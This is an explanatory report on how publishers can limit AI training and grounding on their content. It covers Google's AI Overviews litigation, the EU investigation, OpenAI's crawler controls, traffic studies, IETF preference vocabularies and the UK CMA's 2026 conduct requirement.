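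Google has said the document was an early draft that did not represent a final decision, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google’s AI search policy leaves publishers in a bind, court papers show*. But the recommendation matches what Google later did. When Press Gazette asked about Rogerson's criticism in November 2024, Google advised publishers to use "nosnippet" and "data-nosnippet". It offered nothing like the last two options until 2026, when it introduced its switch for AI features in response to a UK order.

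Bindra also defended the refusal by saying that running separate models for each search feature would have needed a lot more hardware and slowed development. This is a serious objection to a training opt-out inside Search, since Google cannot remove one site's influence from a model it has already trained, but it is much weaker against a grounding opt-out, which only requires the system to skip certain pages when it looks for material. Google was already doing that on Vertex AI, with pages from the same search index.

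Testimony at the trial showed that Google-Extended did not keep publishers' content out of training for all of Google's models. A Justice Department lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct – for use in search," Collins replied. This is consistent with Google's documentation, in which the company promises only to keep opted-out content out of the models behind the Gemini app and Vertex AI.

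### The argument that this was a tie

Economists call this kind of arrangement a tie. A company supplies something its partners cannot do without, on condition that they also accept a second deal they might refuse if it were offered separately. Singh and Scott Morton (2026), whose work Liu summarises, apply the idea to AI Overviews, where publishers need a place in Google Search and the second deal is supplying content to the overview.

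Most textbook examples of tying involve a seller, such as a manufacturer that sells a printer only to customers who also buy its ink. In Google's arrangement, Google is the buyer, and publishers supply content in return for a place in its search results. If publishers could agree to be listed without also agreeing to be summarised, Google might have to offer something extra for the right to summarise, such as money or more prominent links.

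Liu breaks the case against Google into four claims. The first is that websites cannot do without Google Search, and the second is that Google required sites to supply content for AI Overviews in order to appear in Search. The third is that this condition kept sites in AI Overviews that would otherwise have left, and the fourth is that publishers earned less or rival answer engines were worse off as a result. Liu considers the first two established, because a US court found in 2024 that Google has a monopoly in general search and Google's documentation confirms the condition. Nobody could test the third until Google removed the condition, and Liu's results on it come later in this report.

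The fourth claim also concerns competition. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot send websites nearly as many visitors as Google Search does, so they have to pay for content that Google gets free. If that makes it harder for them to compete, users may have fewer good alternatives to Google. Outsiders cannot see enough of these companies' prices and deals to measure the effect.

Tying AI Overviews to ordinary results can also save money, because Google keeps one index for both and a single condition spares it from negotiating with millions of sites. Google has argued publicly that AI is part of how Search works and that publishers are asking it to pull apart a single product. In January 2026, when Google first said it was exploring an opt-out for AI features, its *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* warned that new controls must "avoid breaking Search" in a way that leaves people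 with a fragmented or confusing experience.

### The 2025 ruling on remedies

The court that declared Google a monopolist in 2024 was the first to consider a remedy. After that decision, the US Justice Department and a group of states asked Judge Mehta to make Google offer publishers a separate opt-out for each of its products. A publisher could then have stayed in the search index while refusing to let Google train a language model on its pages.

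On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to order a remedy for publishers, though the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes the problem much as they do. He wrote that publishers were "between a rock and a hard place" because they depended on Google for visits and could not keep their content out of AI Overviews without risking their place in Search. But the governments had called no publishers to testify, and Mehta would not act without evidence.

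The later experiments on AI Overviews would not have been enough to change the outcome, because Mehta gave a second reason that did not depend on evidence of harm. Google had broken the law by contracting with browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to be the default search engine. Its treatment of publishers was different conduct, so an order about publishers would not "fit the wrong".

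Both sides have appealed parts of the search case. They jointly asked the federal appeals court in Washington to give the appeals priority and hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Chegg and Penske

Publishers who wanted a ruling on their own complaint had to sue. Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in early 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, followed in September. According to Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025), Penske was the first major US publisher to sue Google over AI Overviews, and said its sites attracted 120 million visitors a month. Both companies said the overviews had cost them traffic and income, and that Google would not list them in Search unless they let it use their content in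 the summaries.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Penske's complaint separated three uses of its articles: snippets in search results, training for Gemini, and retrieval for AI Overviews. The complaint's main claim was "reciprocal dealing", in which a company does business with a partner only if the partner supplies something in return. In a February 2026 brief, Penske Media (2026) argued that Google and the web had long had a "fundamental fair exchange", in which publishers provided pages and Google sent readers. It said Google had broken this exchange by using its monopoly to get free content for a product that kept readers away.

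Google replied that there had never been such a deal, dismissing the idea as "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" (quoted in MLex, *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims*, 2026). It argued that AI Overviews are a lawful improvement to Search and that a publisher's loss of clicks is not harm to competition (The Fashion Law, *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit*, 2026). It also said that it had simply declined to deal with Penske on Penske's preferred terms. US law usually allows even a monopolist to do that.

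Mehta, who also presided over these cases, had already rejected a similar argument in March 2026. Two local newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had described Google's conduct as tying. Mehta answered that US courts use that term for a seller that makes customers buy a second product, whereas Google was making publishers supply one. Even if Google had coerced them, this was "simply not a tying arrangement in the way courts have understood it", Press Gazette reported. Mehta also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are not separate products, and a tying claim requires two separate products.

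"Tie" has a narrower meaning in law than in economics. Economists ask whether a condition makes people accept terms they would otherwise refuse, and it matters little to them whether those people are buying or selling. The switch Google introduced in 2026 shows that it can list a site in search while keeping it out of AI Overviews. This may not change whether US courts treat the two as separate products, because they look mainly at whether customers want them separately.

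Mehta dismissed the Chegg and Penske suits on 30 September 2026. Their reciprocal dealing claim required an agreement, and the companies had described only an expectation that Google would send them visitors if they made their content available for free. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes Mehta's reasoning: "But an expectation is not an agreement. It is simply how a general search ..."

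The remaining claims failed too. Mehta found too little proof of separate products in the tying claim and too vague a market definition in the attempted-monopoly claim, according to the Japanese trade report *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). The state-law claims ended without a hearing.

Because Mehta dismissed the suits at the first stage, the court never weighed evidence about how many visits or how much income the companies had lost. Mehta wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but suggested that Congress or regulators were better placed to deal with it (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). Chegg and Penske have appealed. Mehta issued all of these US rulings, so the appeals will be the first time other judges consider whether antitrust law covers the arrangement.

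### The European Commission's case

The European Commission opened a formal investigation, case AT.40983, on 9 December 2025. According to Liu, it is examining whether publishers could refuse to let Google use their pages for AI Overviews. The Independent Publishers Alliance, a group of 45 publishers, had filed a complaint with the Commission in June 2025. Liu still described the investigation as ongoing in late November 2026.

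The reasoning that defeated Chegg and Penske may carry less weight under EU law, which prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading terms even without an agreement between the two sides. The Commission would still have to show that Google's terms were unfair, and Google can answer that publishers always had the snippet controls. The 45 percent loss in Google's 2019 experiment would count against that defence.

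Google's new switch gives publishers in Europe the option they were asking for, so the Commission may have less reason to order one. It could still rule on the period before the switch. AI Overviews became a default in the EU in early 2025, and until 31 August 2026 sites there could not refuse them without hurting their ordinary search listings.

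## ChatGPT: separate crawlers for training and for search

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives websites separate controls for training and for search, so a site can refuse one and allow the other. Google offered nothing like this before 2026. Google-Extended covered both training and grounding in Gemini, and a site that wanted to leave AI Overviews had to give up its snippets. Publishers' choices about OpenAI's crawlers therefore show which use they prefer to refuse, and researchers have begun to estimate what publishers lose by refusing.

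### OpenAI's three agents

OpenAI fetches web pages under several names, and a site can write a robots.txt rule for each. OpenAI describes the three that matter to publishers as follows.

| Name | Why it fetches pages | What blocking it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | To collect text that may go into training | Tells OpenAI not to train its general-purpose models on the site |
| OAI-SearchBot | To find pages for ChatGPT's search features | Keeps the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a plain link to it may still appear |
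| ChatGPT-User | To open a page because a user's question calls for it | Possibly nothing, because robots.txt rules "may not apply" |

A fourth program, OAI-AdsBot, only visits pages that advertisers submit.

If the owner of the gardening site blocks GPTBot and allows OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT can still find the page on lawn weeds, use its advice in an answer and link to it, so the site's visits from ChatGPT don't change. If the owner does the reverse, OpenAI may use the page to train a later model, but ChatGPT will answer questions about weeds from other gardening sites and link to those. OpenAI says a change to the search rule takes about 24 hours to take effect. A change to the training rule can affect only models that OpenAI hasn't trained yet.

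OpenAI doesn't let a site opt out of being summarised and still appear as an ordinary search result. ChatGPT search produces a written answer, and a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot loses both its place in that answer and the citation. At most, it can appear as the plain link in the table, which OpenAI calls a navigational link.

Site owners also have to trust OpenAI on much of this. When a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use the copy for both training and search, so the site's server logs don't show which use a visit served. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, note that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page that ChatGPT-User opened during one of them could end up in the training data even if the site blocks GPTBot. They also cite two 2025 studies in which OpenAI's crawlers obeyed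 robots.txt.

The arrangement gives publishers the least control over ChatGPT-User. On 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that committed ChatGPT-User to following robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI reasons that because a person requested the page, the usual rules for automatic crawling may not apply. But that person may read the page's contents in ChatGPT and never visit the site, just as with a search answer. To stop these fetches, a publisher has to block them at its own server, using the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes for them.

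### What publishers block

Publishers who use these controls block training more often than search. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, compared how 9,611 news and media publishers treated the training and search crawlers of the same AI company. The share blocking training was 18 percentage points higher than the share blocking search among outlets rated high for factual accuracy, and 4 points higher among those rated low. Of the highly rated outlets, 47 percent restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 percent of the low-rated ones.

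Zhu's explanation is that publishers see training as taking their work and search as something that may send them readers. A publisher that hopes to sell its archive to an AI company also has a reason to withhold it from training in the meantime.

The ease of blocking also affected the figures. The gap between blocks on training crawlers and blocks on search crawlers opened in August 2023, when OpenAI announced the name GPTBot, giving sites an obvious crawler to block. It narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool for blocking AI crawlers as a group and blocks on search crawlers began to catch up. So neither the gap nor its narrowing is a reliable measure of what publishers want. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Search until 31 October 2024, so few publishers had much reason to think about search crawlers in 2023. Later, some publishers that used Cloudflare's tool to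 stop training may have unintentionally blocked AI search as well.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same preference in September 2025. Of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot. The share was 55.4 percent among outlets with a high factual rating and 3.7 percent among those with a low one. Outlets at every level of factual rating blocked GPTBot more often than ChatGPT-User. Among the million most visited websites of all kinds, 10.6 percent blocked GPTBot and 6.5 percent blocked ChatGPT-User.

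Small software companies have less to protect and more to gain from being found. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt rules of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those left every AI search crawler open. No site blocked a search crawler while leaving all the training crawlers open, and 467 didn't mention AI crawlers. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but the counts are simple.

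### What a block costs

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, examined whether publishers lose readers when they block AI companies. They studied the period from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. They stopped there because losses from AI Overviews would have been hard to tell apart from losses caused by blocking.

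Zhao and Berman used archived copies of robots.txt to find out when each publisher first blocked a generative AI crawler. About three quarters of the top publishers did so, starting in mid-2023. Because publishers began blocking in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could compare the change in a publisher's traffic after it blocked with the change over the same weeks at publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design. The core sample has only 30 newspaper sites, but they account for 70 percent of the recorded visits to the 500 news sites in the wider sample.

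In the April 2026 version of the paper, weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of a block. A panel that records the browsing of US households showed a similar fall, though the estimate was less precise, so the loss probably isn't just bots disappearing from the visitor count. An earlier version put the loss at 23 percent of all traffic and 14 percent of human traffic. Both versions show a loss, but estimates that shrink this much between drafts depend heavily on the choice of data and method.

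Even a 7 percent loss is hard to explain, because chatbots were sending publishers few readers at the time. The average newspaper in the core sample had about 5.7 million visits a day, so it would have lost about 400,000 of them. Zhao and Berman think the main cause is that chatbots mention a newspaper less after it blocks them, so fewer people think of going to it directly. But blocking GPTBot doesn't change a model that OpenAI has already trained, so it could hardly reduce mentions within six weeks. Blocking a crawler that fetches pages for live answers could work that fast, but ChatGPT Search did not exist yet. Publishers may also have started blocking when they saw trouble coming, in which case something other than the block caused the fall.

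The paper can't separate the effect of blocking training crawlers from that of blocking search crawlers because it treats AI crawlers as one class. It dates each publisher's block from the first time it disallowed crawlers related to generative AI, whether they collected text for training or pages for answers. A publisher that concludes that blocking AI reduces traffic by 7 percent might let GPTBot, the training crawler, back in to recover readers whom only a search crawler could bring. Yu-Kai Lin (2026) studies the crawlers separately and finds that news sites lose traffic rank, their position among sites ordered by visits, when they block the search crawler but not the training crawler. This is what one would expect, since only the rule for OpenAI's search crawler determines whether ChatGPT's answers can link to a site.

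### How many visits ChatGPT sends

A publisher that blocks OAI-SearchBot can lose only the referrals ChatGPT was sending, which so far are few. Shi and colleagues reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 61.7 million Google searches from the browsing records of US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside site accompanied 5.4 percent of the sessions and 31.1 percent of the searches. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in those ten months, compared with under a tenth for Google.

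In total, Google sent outside sites 31.5 million visits and ChatGPT sent 168,000, or one for every 187 from Google. At that ratio, the gardening site with 370 visits a month from Google would get two from ChatGPT.

A site that depends on advertising might not even get those two. Ad-supported sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's. Reference works, software tools, academic publishers and sites for programmers received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

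ChatGPT sessions differ from Google searches partly because people often use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. Shi and colleagues tried to allow for this. The gap was still 29 percentage points when they compared the same household's use of both services and adjusted for changes from week to week. It was about the same when they compared sessions and searches that took place amid similar browsing, such as a series of visits to reference sites.

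ChatGPT has grown since then. Its monthly referral rate rose from about 2.6 percent to a peak near 6.7 percent during the study. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that people search with ChatGPT about a fifth as often as with Google, not counting questions that ChatGPT answers without looking at the web. For every 100 Google searches, there would be about 20 in ChatGPT. About 31 of the Google searches would lead to a visit, compared with only one of the ChatGPT searches at the study's average rate. That rate is probably too low for this comparison because it includes sessions with no web search, but even if the true rate were three times as high, only about three of the ChatGPT searches would lead to a visit.

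### Answers from memory

Because these numbers are small, one could object to the idea that retrieval matters more than training. ChatGPT may reduce visits to publishers mainly by answering from memory, using what its models learned from publishers' pages. Someone who would once have searched Google for "how to get rid of moss", and perhaps clicked on a gardening site, asks ChatGPT instead and gets an answer with no links. In the visit equation, training has then reduced the number of searches.

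The timing supports this. Padilla and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues extend, found that conventional searches gradually declined in households that took up AI chatbots in 2022 and 2023, at least ten months before ChatGPT Search launched. If the chatbots caused the decline, it must have been largely through answers drawn from their training.

Shi and colleagues used two designs to find out what web search added. In the first, they followed 1,008 households from the week they began using ChatGPT regularly (at least three weeks in a row) and compared them with households that would begin later. This comparison produced the 39 percent fall in conventional searches mentioned in the opening section. Households that started on or after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened web search to people without an account, cut back on conventional searches sooner than those that had started before.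 This suggests that retrieval adds to any effect of answers from the model's memory. The evidence is weak, though, because someone starting a new job might take up ChatGPT, use it and Google heavily for a few weeks and then need both less.

The second design relies on OpenAI's decision to give web search to households already using ChatGPT without an account on 5 February. The researchers compared them with households that had been using Google's Gemini. Since the ChatGPT users could already get answers from the model's training, any change would come from the new access to web search. They used ChatGPT more afterwards, but only those that had searched little before measurably cut back on conventional searches, by 3.71 a week. If 31.1 percent of those searches would have led to an outside visit, each of these households made a little over one fewer visit a week.

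It isn't clear that publishers lost those visits. The referrals that declined after the change were mostly to software tools and shopping brands, and the decline is only weakly significant. Neither design separates the effect of memory on searching from the effect of retrieval. Memory probably accounts for a good deal of the fall in searching, so it would be wrong to say that training does publishers no harm.

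But that harm comes from training on the web as a whole. One site's refusal hardly changes what a model can answer, because other sites cover the same topics and earlier copies of the refusing site remain in circulation. Many AI developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey for IPTC, the news industry standards body, 41.3 percent of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a training collection drawn from Common Crawl's archive. They found that more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl was no longer allowed to fetch by August 2025, though the text was still in the collection.

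Even a large group of publishers may supply only a small part of the training data. In FineWeb, the broader collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release as more of them blocked crawlers. Yet the proportion of FineWeb that counted as educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since. These measures don't capture everything that makes journalism useful to a model, but they give little reason to expect models to run short of general knowledge because newspapers opt out.

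A refusal matters more when a site has information that exists nowhere else, but most facts on most sites can also be found elsewhere. If only the gardening site had recorded which weedkillers failed in one valley over twenty years, and no earlier copy was available, a model could not learn those records without the site's permission.

If a rule kept most of the web out of training, models would know less, and some people might go back to Google. But AI companies could compensate by retrieving pages more often. Publishers' traffic would then depend again on whether they could refuse retrieval and on how many readers clicked through from the answers.

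### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Rules that name OpenAI's crawlers apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic has ClaudeBot for training and Claude-SearchBot for search, Perplexity has its own crawlers, and new ones keep appearing. A publisher that wants the same policy everywhere has to keep a list of crawlers up to date. Alternatively, it could name the use it objects to and let each company apply that rule to its own crawlers.

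Cloudflare's version is the Content Signals Policy, which adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI input (including grounding) and AI training. Cloudflare said it would add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. The proposal also went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, as a draft titled *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). The draft expired on 4 April 2026. Mehri and colleagues found a Content Signals line on 26 of their 569 start-up sites but did not check whether any AI company's systems read it.

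### The IETF's three categories

For nearly two years an IETF working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, has been trying to agree on a common vocabulary. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, propose three categories in the September draft:

| Category | What it covers | What it means for the gardening site |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | Using a page to change the parameters of a generative model | The page helps to train the next model |
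| AI Use | Giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly | The page helps to write an answer in ChatGPT or an AI Overview |
| Search | Selecting pages and directing users to them, with a link and, at most, excerpts that help users judge relevance | The page appears as an ordinary result with a snippet |

Search does not include generated summaries, and this is the most important detail for publishers' traffic. A site could allow Search and refuse the other two, and a company that honoured the request would list the page and link to it but keep it out of generated answers. OpenAI's own controls don't offer this combination.

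Keller and Thomson also address a practical complaint from search companies, which train models to rank results. Allowing Search permits that training if the models and their output serve only search in this narrow sense. A site could therefore refuse AI Training without harming its ranking. In a companion draft, the IETF group describes how to attach the preferences to pages, through robots.txt or the information a server sends with each page.

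The vocabulary is still a working draft, with a note from Keller and Thomson that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. It also leaves each company free to decide whether to follow the preferences it receives. A site would have little chance of catching a company that ignored them, because a preference about use applies after the page has left the site. With a robots.txt block, the owner can at least see in the server's records whether a crawler came anyway.

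### The dispute over grounding

According to the blog post *aipref update*, an account of the working group's debates over an earlier draft, websites most often ask to appear in search and nowhere else. Participants found this preference hard to define. Search companies said they could not guarantee a page's proper ranking if they had to leave it out of any part of their processing. Others argued that search engines and chatbots now form a continuum, so any definition of "traditional" search would soon be out of date. It was also unclear whether showing a link is enough to "direct" a user to a page.

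Microsoft suggested controlling only what users see. Under one of its options, a company could either show a page's exact words with a link or not show the page at all. This would let search engines keep using AI internally while protecting publishers from having their work paraphrased. However, some participants thought that calling such a narrow service "search" misrepresented what search products now do.

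The group has made more progress on training than on grounding. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reported in early November that the group was close to settling a definition of training and, after more heated discussion, had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. The wider category, variously called AI use, inference and grounding, was still contentious. One open question is whether a page counts as "directly provided by the user" when the user only gives its address. The answer would help determine whether a refusal of AI Use covers some of what ChatGPT-User does.

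### A shared signal for training only

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single robots.txt instruction that sites can use to refuse AI training by all four companies. A site names the use rather than a crawler, and can apply the rule to the whole site or to chosen sections. The design comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no formal standing there, but Cooper points out that the backing of four such large companies could make it the usual method whatever the IETF decides.

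None of the companies had begun to honour the instruction when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google plans to follow early that year, OpenAI says it will do so "in the coming months", and Anthropic has given no date (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Search Engine World advises sites that want to stay out of OpenAI's training to keep their GPTBot rule until OpenAI's support is active.

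Google will also apply the new instruction to grounding in Gemini, as it does with Google-Extended, so a site that uses the instruction to refuse training will no longer appear in Gemini's grounded answers. Rankings in Google and Bing will not change.

Cooper's main criticism is that the companies announced no equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market, and they could have used the working group's existing definition of search to make it easy for a site to allow search and refuse training in the same place. The new instruction also doesn't let a site refuse to be summarised. It spares publishers a long list of crawler names, but a site that adds it in 2027 will still have to use each company's own controls for AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search answers.

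The companies may have been able to agree on training partly because many of them had already made promises about it. Most of the largest American and European AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express. Pressure over grounding comes more obviously from competition law, where the main complaint is that Google made sites accept the use of their content in AI answers as a condition of appearing in search.

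On 25 November 2026 the working group's chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, ruled that argument out of its discussions. They announced in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026) that they would treat sustained antitrust arguments as out of scope and moderate them as disruptive. Participants may still state briefly that their company's antitrust rules keep them out of a discussion. The group can still discuss what it means for a site to refuse grounding, but not whether a company with Google's share of the search market should be free to ignore the refusal.

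## The UK rule of June 2026 on Google's use of publishers' content

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in ordinary search results. The order, which the CMA calls a world first, also covers AI training, links to sources and data on clicks.

### A power that needs no wrongdoing

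Chegg and Penske had to show that Google had broken US antitrust law. Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules on its behaviour in that activity, without finding that the company has acted anti-competitively.

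Each requirement must serve at least one of three aims (fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency), be of a type listed in the Act, and be proportionate to its aim. The CMA relied partly on a type that let it stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to supply content to its AI products as well as its search engine. This is close to the tying claim that Judge Mehta rejected, but the UK Act applies whether Google or the publisher is the buyer.

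The CMA began investigating Google's position in search in January 2025, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). It designated Google on 10 October 2025, proposed the publisher rule on 28 January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. The rule was the CMA's first conduct requirement for any company, and it lasts until the designation ends on 10 October 2030. Two more requirements for Google, on fair ranking and data portability, followed on 17 June, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*.

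### What Google must do

The rule covers pages that Google collects for its search engine, including when it uses them in other products such as the Gemini app. The CMA set out the duties and dates in a one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, in August:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Let publishers refuse training, including fine-tuning, for AI models inside and outside Search | 3 December 2026 |
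| Let publishers refuse grounding outside Search, for example in the Gemini app | 3 December 2026 |
| Let publishers refuse grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode for a directory (a section of a site) | 3 December 2026 |
| Let publishers refuse grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode for a single page | 3 March 2027 |
| Not penalise publishers that refuse | 3 December 2026 |
| Report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI features, and help publishers identify the visits they bring | 3 December 2026 |
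| Attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach the source | 3 December 2026 |

Because of the ban on penalties, a site loses much less traffic by refusing grounding. Google may not lower a site's ranking or change its ordinary listing because it refused, so the snippet stays. The site from earlier sections gets 84,200 visits a month when 42 percent of searches show an overview. Removing its snippets could have cut that to 46,300. With the new control, it would lose at most the clicks on its citations, about 2,100 a month if these make up 8 percent of its clicks on searches with an overview. It would still have about 82,100 visits.

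Publishers anywhere in the world can use the controls, but Google only has to apply them to answers shown to people in the UK. The CMA included foreign publishers so that a site that left AI Overviews wouldn't lose readers to foreign rivals that had no right to leave. It also barred Google from retaliating in other countries, for instance by ranking a site lower there. A UK-only opt-out would have had limited value for a newspaper like the Guardian, which earns 38 percent of its revenue overseas.

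Google may not get around a refusal by paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages, and publishers objected to this. Guardian Media Group argued that information isn't free for every use just because anyone can download it. The CMA replied that these datasets are open to everyone, so Google gains no advantage in them from its position in search. The exception leaves a real gap for sites that want to stay out of training, but it matters less for visits because an old copy of a page is a poor substitute for retrieving the current one.

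### How fine-tuning came into the rule

The January proposal let publishers refuse both training and grounding outside Search, but only grounding inside it. Publishers including the Financial Times, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group warned that Google could respond by fine-tuning its Search models on pages it was no longer allowed to retrieve.

Suppose the gardening site withholds its page on clover from grounding. Google could no longer retrieve the page when writing an answer, but it could still use the page to fine-tune the model behind AI Overviews. The model might later give much the same advice from its parameters, without citing the page.

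The loophole would have worked better for some subjects than others. Advice about clover hardly changes from year to year, but a fine-tuned model has no information about this morning's news until Google trains it again. A single site's pages also have little influence on a model. The loophole would therefore have been most useful to Google for reference material from many sites. The CMA treated it as a risk, and its decision cites no instance of Google using it.

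Google objected that fine-tuning had nothing to do with the concern about lost visits. That is largely right for any one publisher, but the CMA had other reasons to include fine-tuning in the rule. Google benefits from fine-tuning on publishers' pages, so a publisher that can refuse it has something more to sell. Refusing grounding is also worth less if Google can partly replace grounding with fine-tuning.

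Google also warned that it used the same models for other jobs, including ranking, so leaving pages out might make Google worse at judging those pages' relevance. Some publishers replied that the systems for ranking and for writing answers were already separate. The CMA concluded that Google could mitigate the risk, but it redacted part of its reasoning on costs as confidential in the published decision, so outsiders can't fully check it.

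Google then conceded to the CMA that it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models that only write AI answers in Search, and said it didn't expect to need another control. Google-Extended, which used to have no effect on Search, would therefore cover this kind of fine-tuning.

### Separate controls for each use and each feature

Many publishers wanted separate switches for training, fine-tuning and grounding so that they could set a price for each. Several also wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They feared that with a single switch, publishers would feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews, which appear at the top of the results page, and would then have to accept AI Mode too.

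Google said Search was a single product and that people increasingly moved between the two features in one session. It also raised a "free-riding" problem, since a publisher could allow grounding, which brings visits, but refuse the training that makes the product possible. This objection has some merit, but OpenAI already lets publishers make that choice.

The CMA turned down both requests. It accepted that more switches could work inside Search, but thought they would be more burdensome and might confuse publishers. It had also seen no evidence that publishers needed them. Outside Search, it left Google-Extended as a single control, so a site that wants citations in the Gemini app must let Google train on its pages.

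Inside Search, a publisher can in effect control grounding and training separately. A setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, covers grounding, and Google-Extended covers training. A publisher still can't choose AI Overviews without AI Mode.

The CMA was firmer about control over single pages. Google argued that this would require crawling pages repeatedly and make results inconsistent for users. The CMA had seen no evidence of extra crawling and pointed out that Google already obeys page-level tags for other purposes. It moved the duty from its explanatory notes into the rule itself, but gave Google nine months instead of six to build the control. Google also worried that the industry might settle on a different system from the one it built, so the CMA said it would consider changing the rule if a common standard emerged. The IETF's work on AI preferences could produce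 one.

Page-level control suits sites that depend on Google for some pages but not others. The gardening site might keep its page of local plant sales in AI answers, where a mention could bring customers, but withhold its twenty-year record of failed weedkillers, which no other site could replace.

### Why the CMA did not order a second crawler

Many publishers wanted crawler separation, in which Google would use one crawler for ordinary search and another for AI. A site could then block the AI crawler in robots.txt, as it can with OpenAI's GPTBot, and check in its server records whether Google had obeyed. The BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and Cloudflare argued that separation would work better than switches run by Google. Publishers would learn how often Google fetched their pages and why, and could more easily use outside tools and marketplaces to sell access.

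The CMA considered the two remedies comparably effective. Separate crawlers wouldn't prove that Google was obeying, because it could still pass pages collected by its search crawler to its AI systems. The CMA would have to inspect those systems under either remedy.

The CMA decided against requiring a second crawler because it would have to fetch much of the web again. The extra load would be small for each site but would add up across the whole index. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft, which has its own search engine, also thought it disproportionate. Publishers replied that Google already ran several crawlers. The CMA responded with figures from May 2025, when Googlebot did about half of all web crawling and Google's other crawlers, apart from the one for images, together did 4.3 percent. Because those crawlers are so small, they provide little evidence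 of how much load a duplicate of Googlebot would add.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which several publishers disputed. The CMA said it needed to know only their rough size, and that its own check suggested the duplicated crawling could be enough to decide the matter. Under the CMA's choice, publishers still depend on Google and the regulator for proof that a refusal works.

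### Attribution and click data

For sites that stay in AI answers, the rule requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute their content clearly and accurately. Many publishers wanted a minimum standard or a duty to give sources "prominent" links. The January draft had suggested crediting any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but Google said this might force it to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped that phrase and let Google weigh attribution against user experience, design and the diversity of sources.

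It also decided against a special complaints process for wrong or missing credits, because Google's index contains billions of sites. Google must instead explain how it selects and checks sources, and how publishers can report mistakes. Agarwal and Sen's results suggest that none of this will change visits much.

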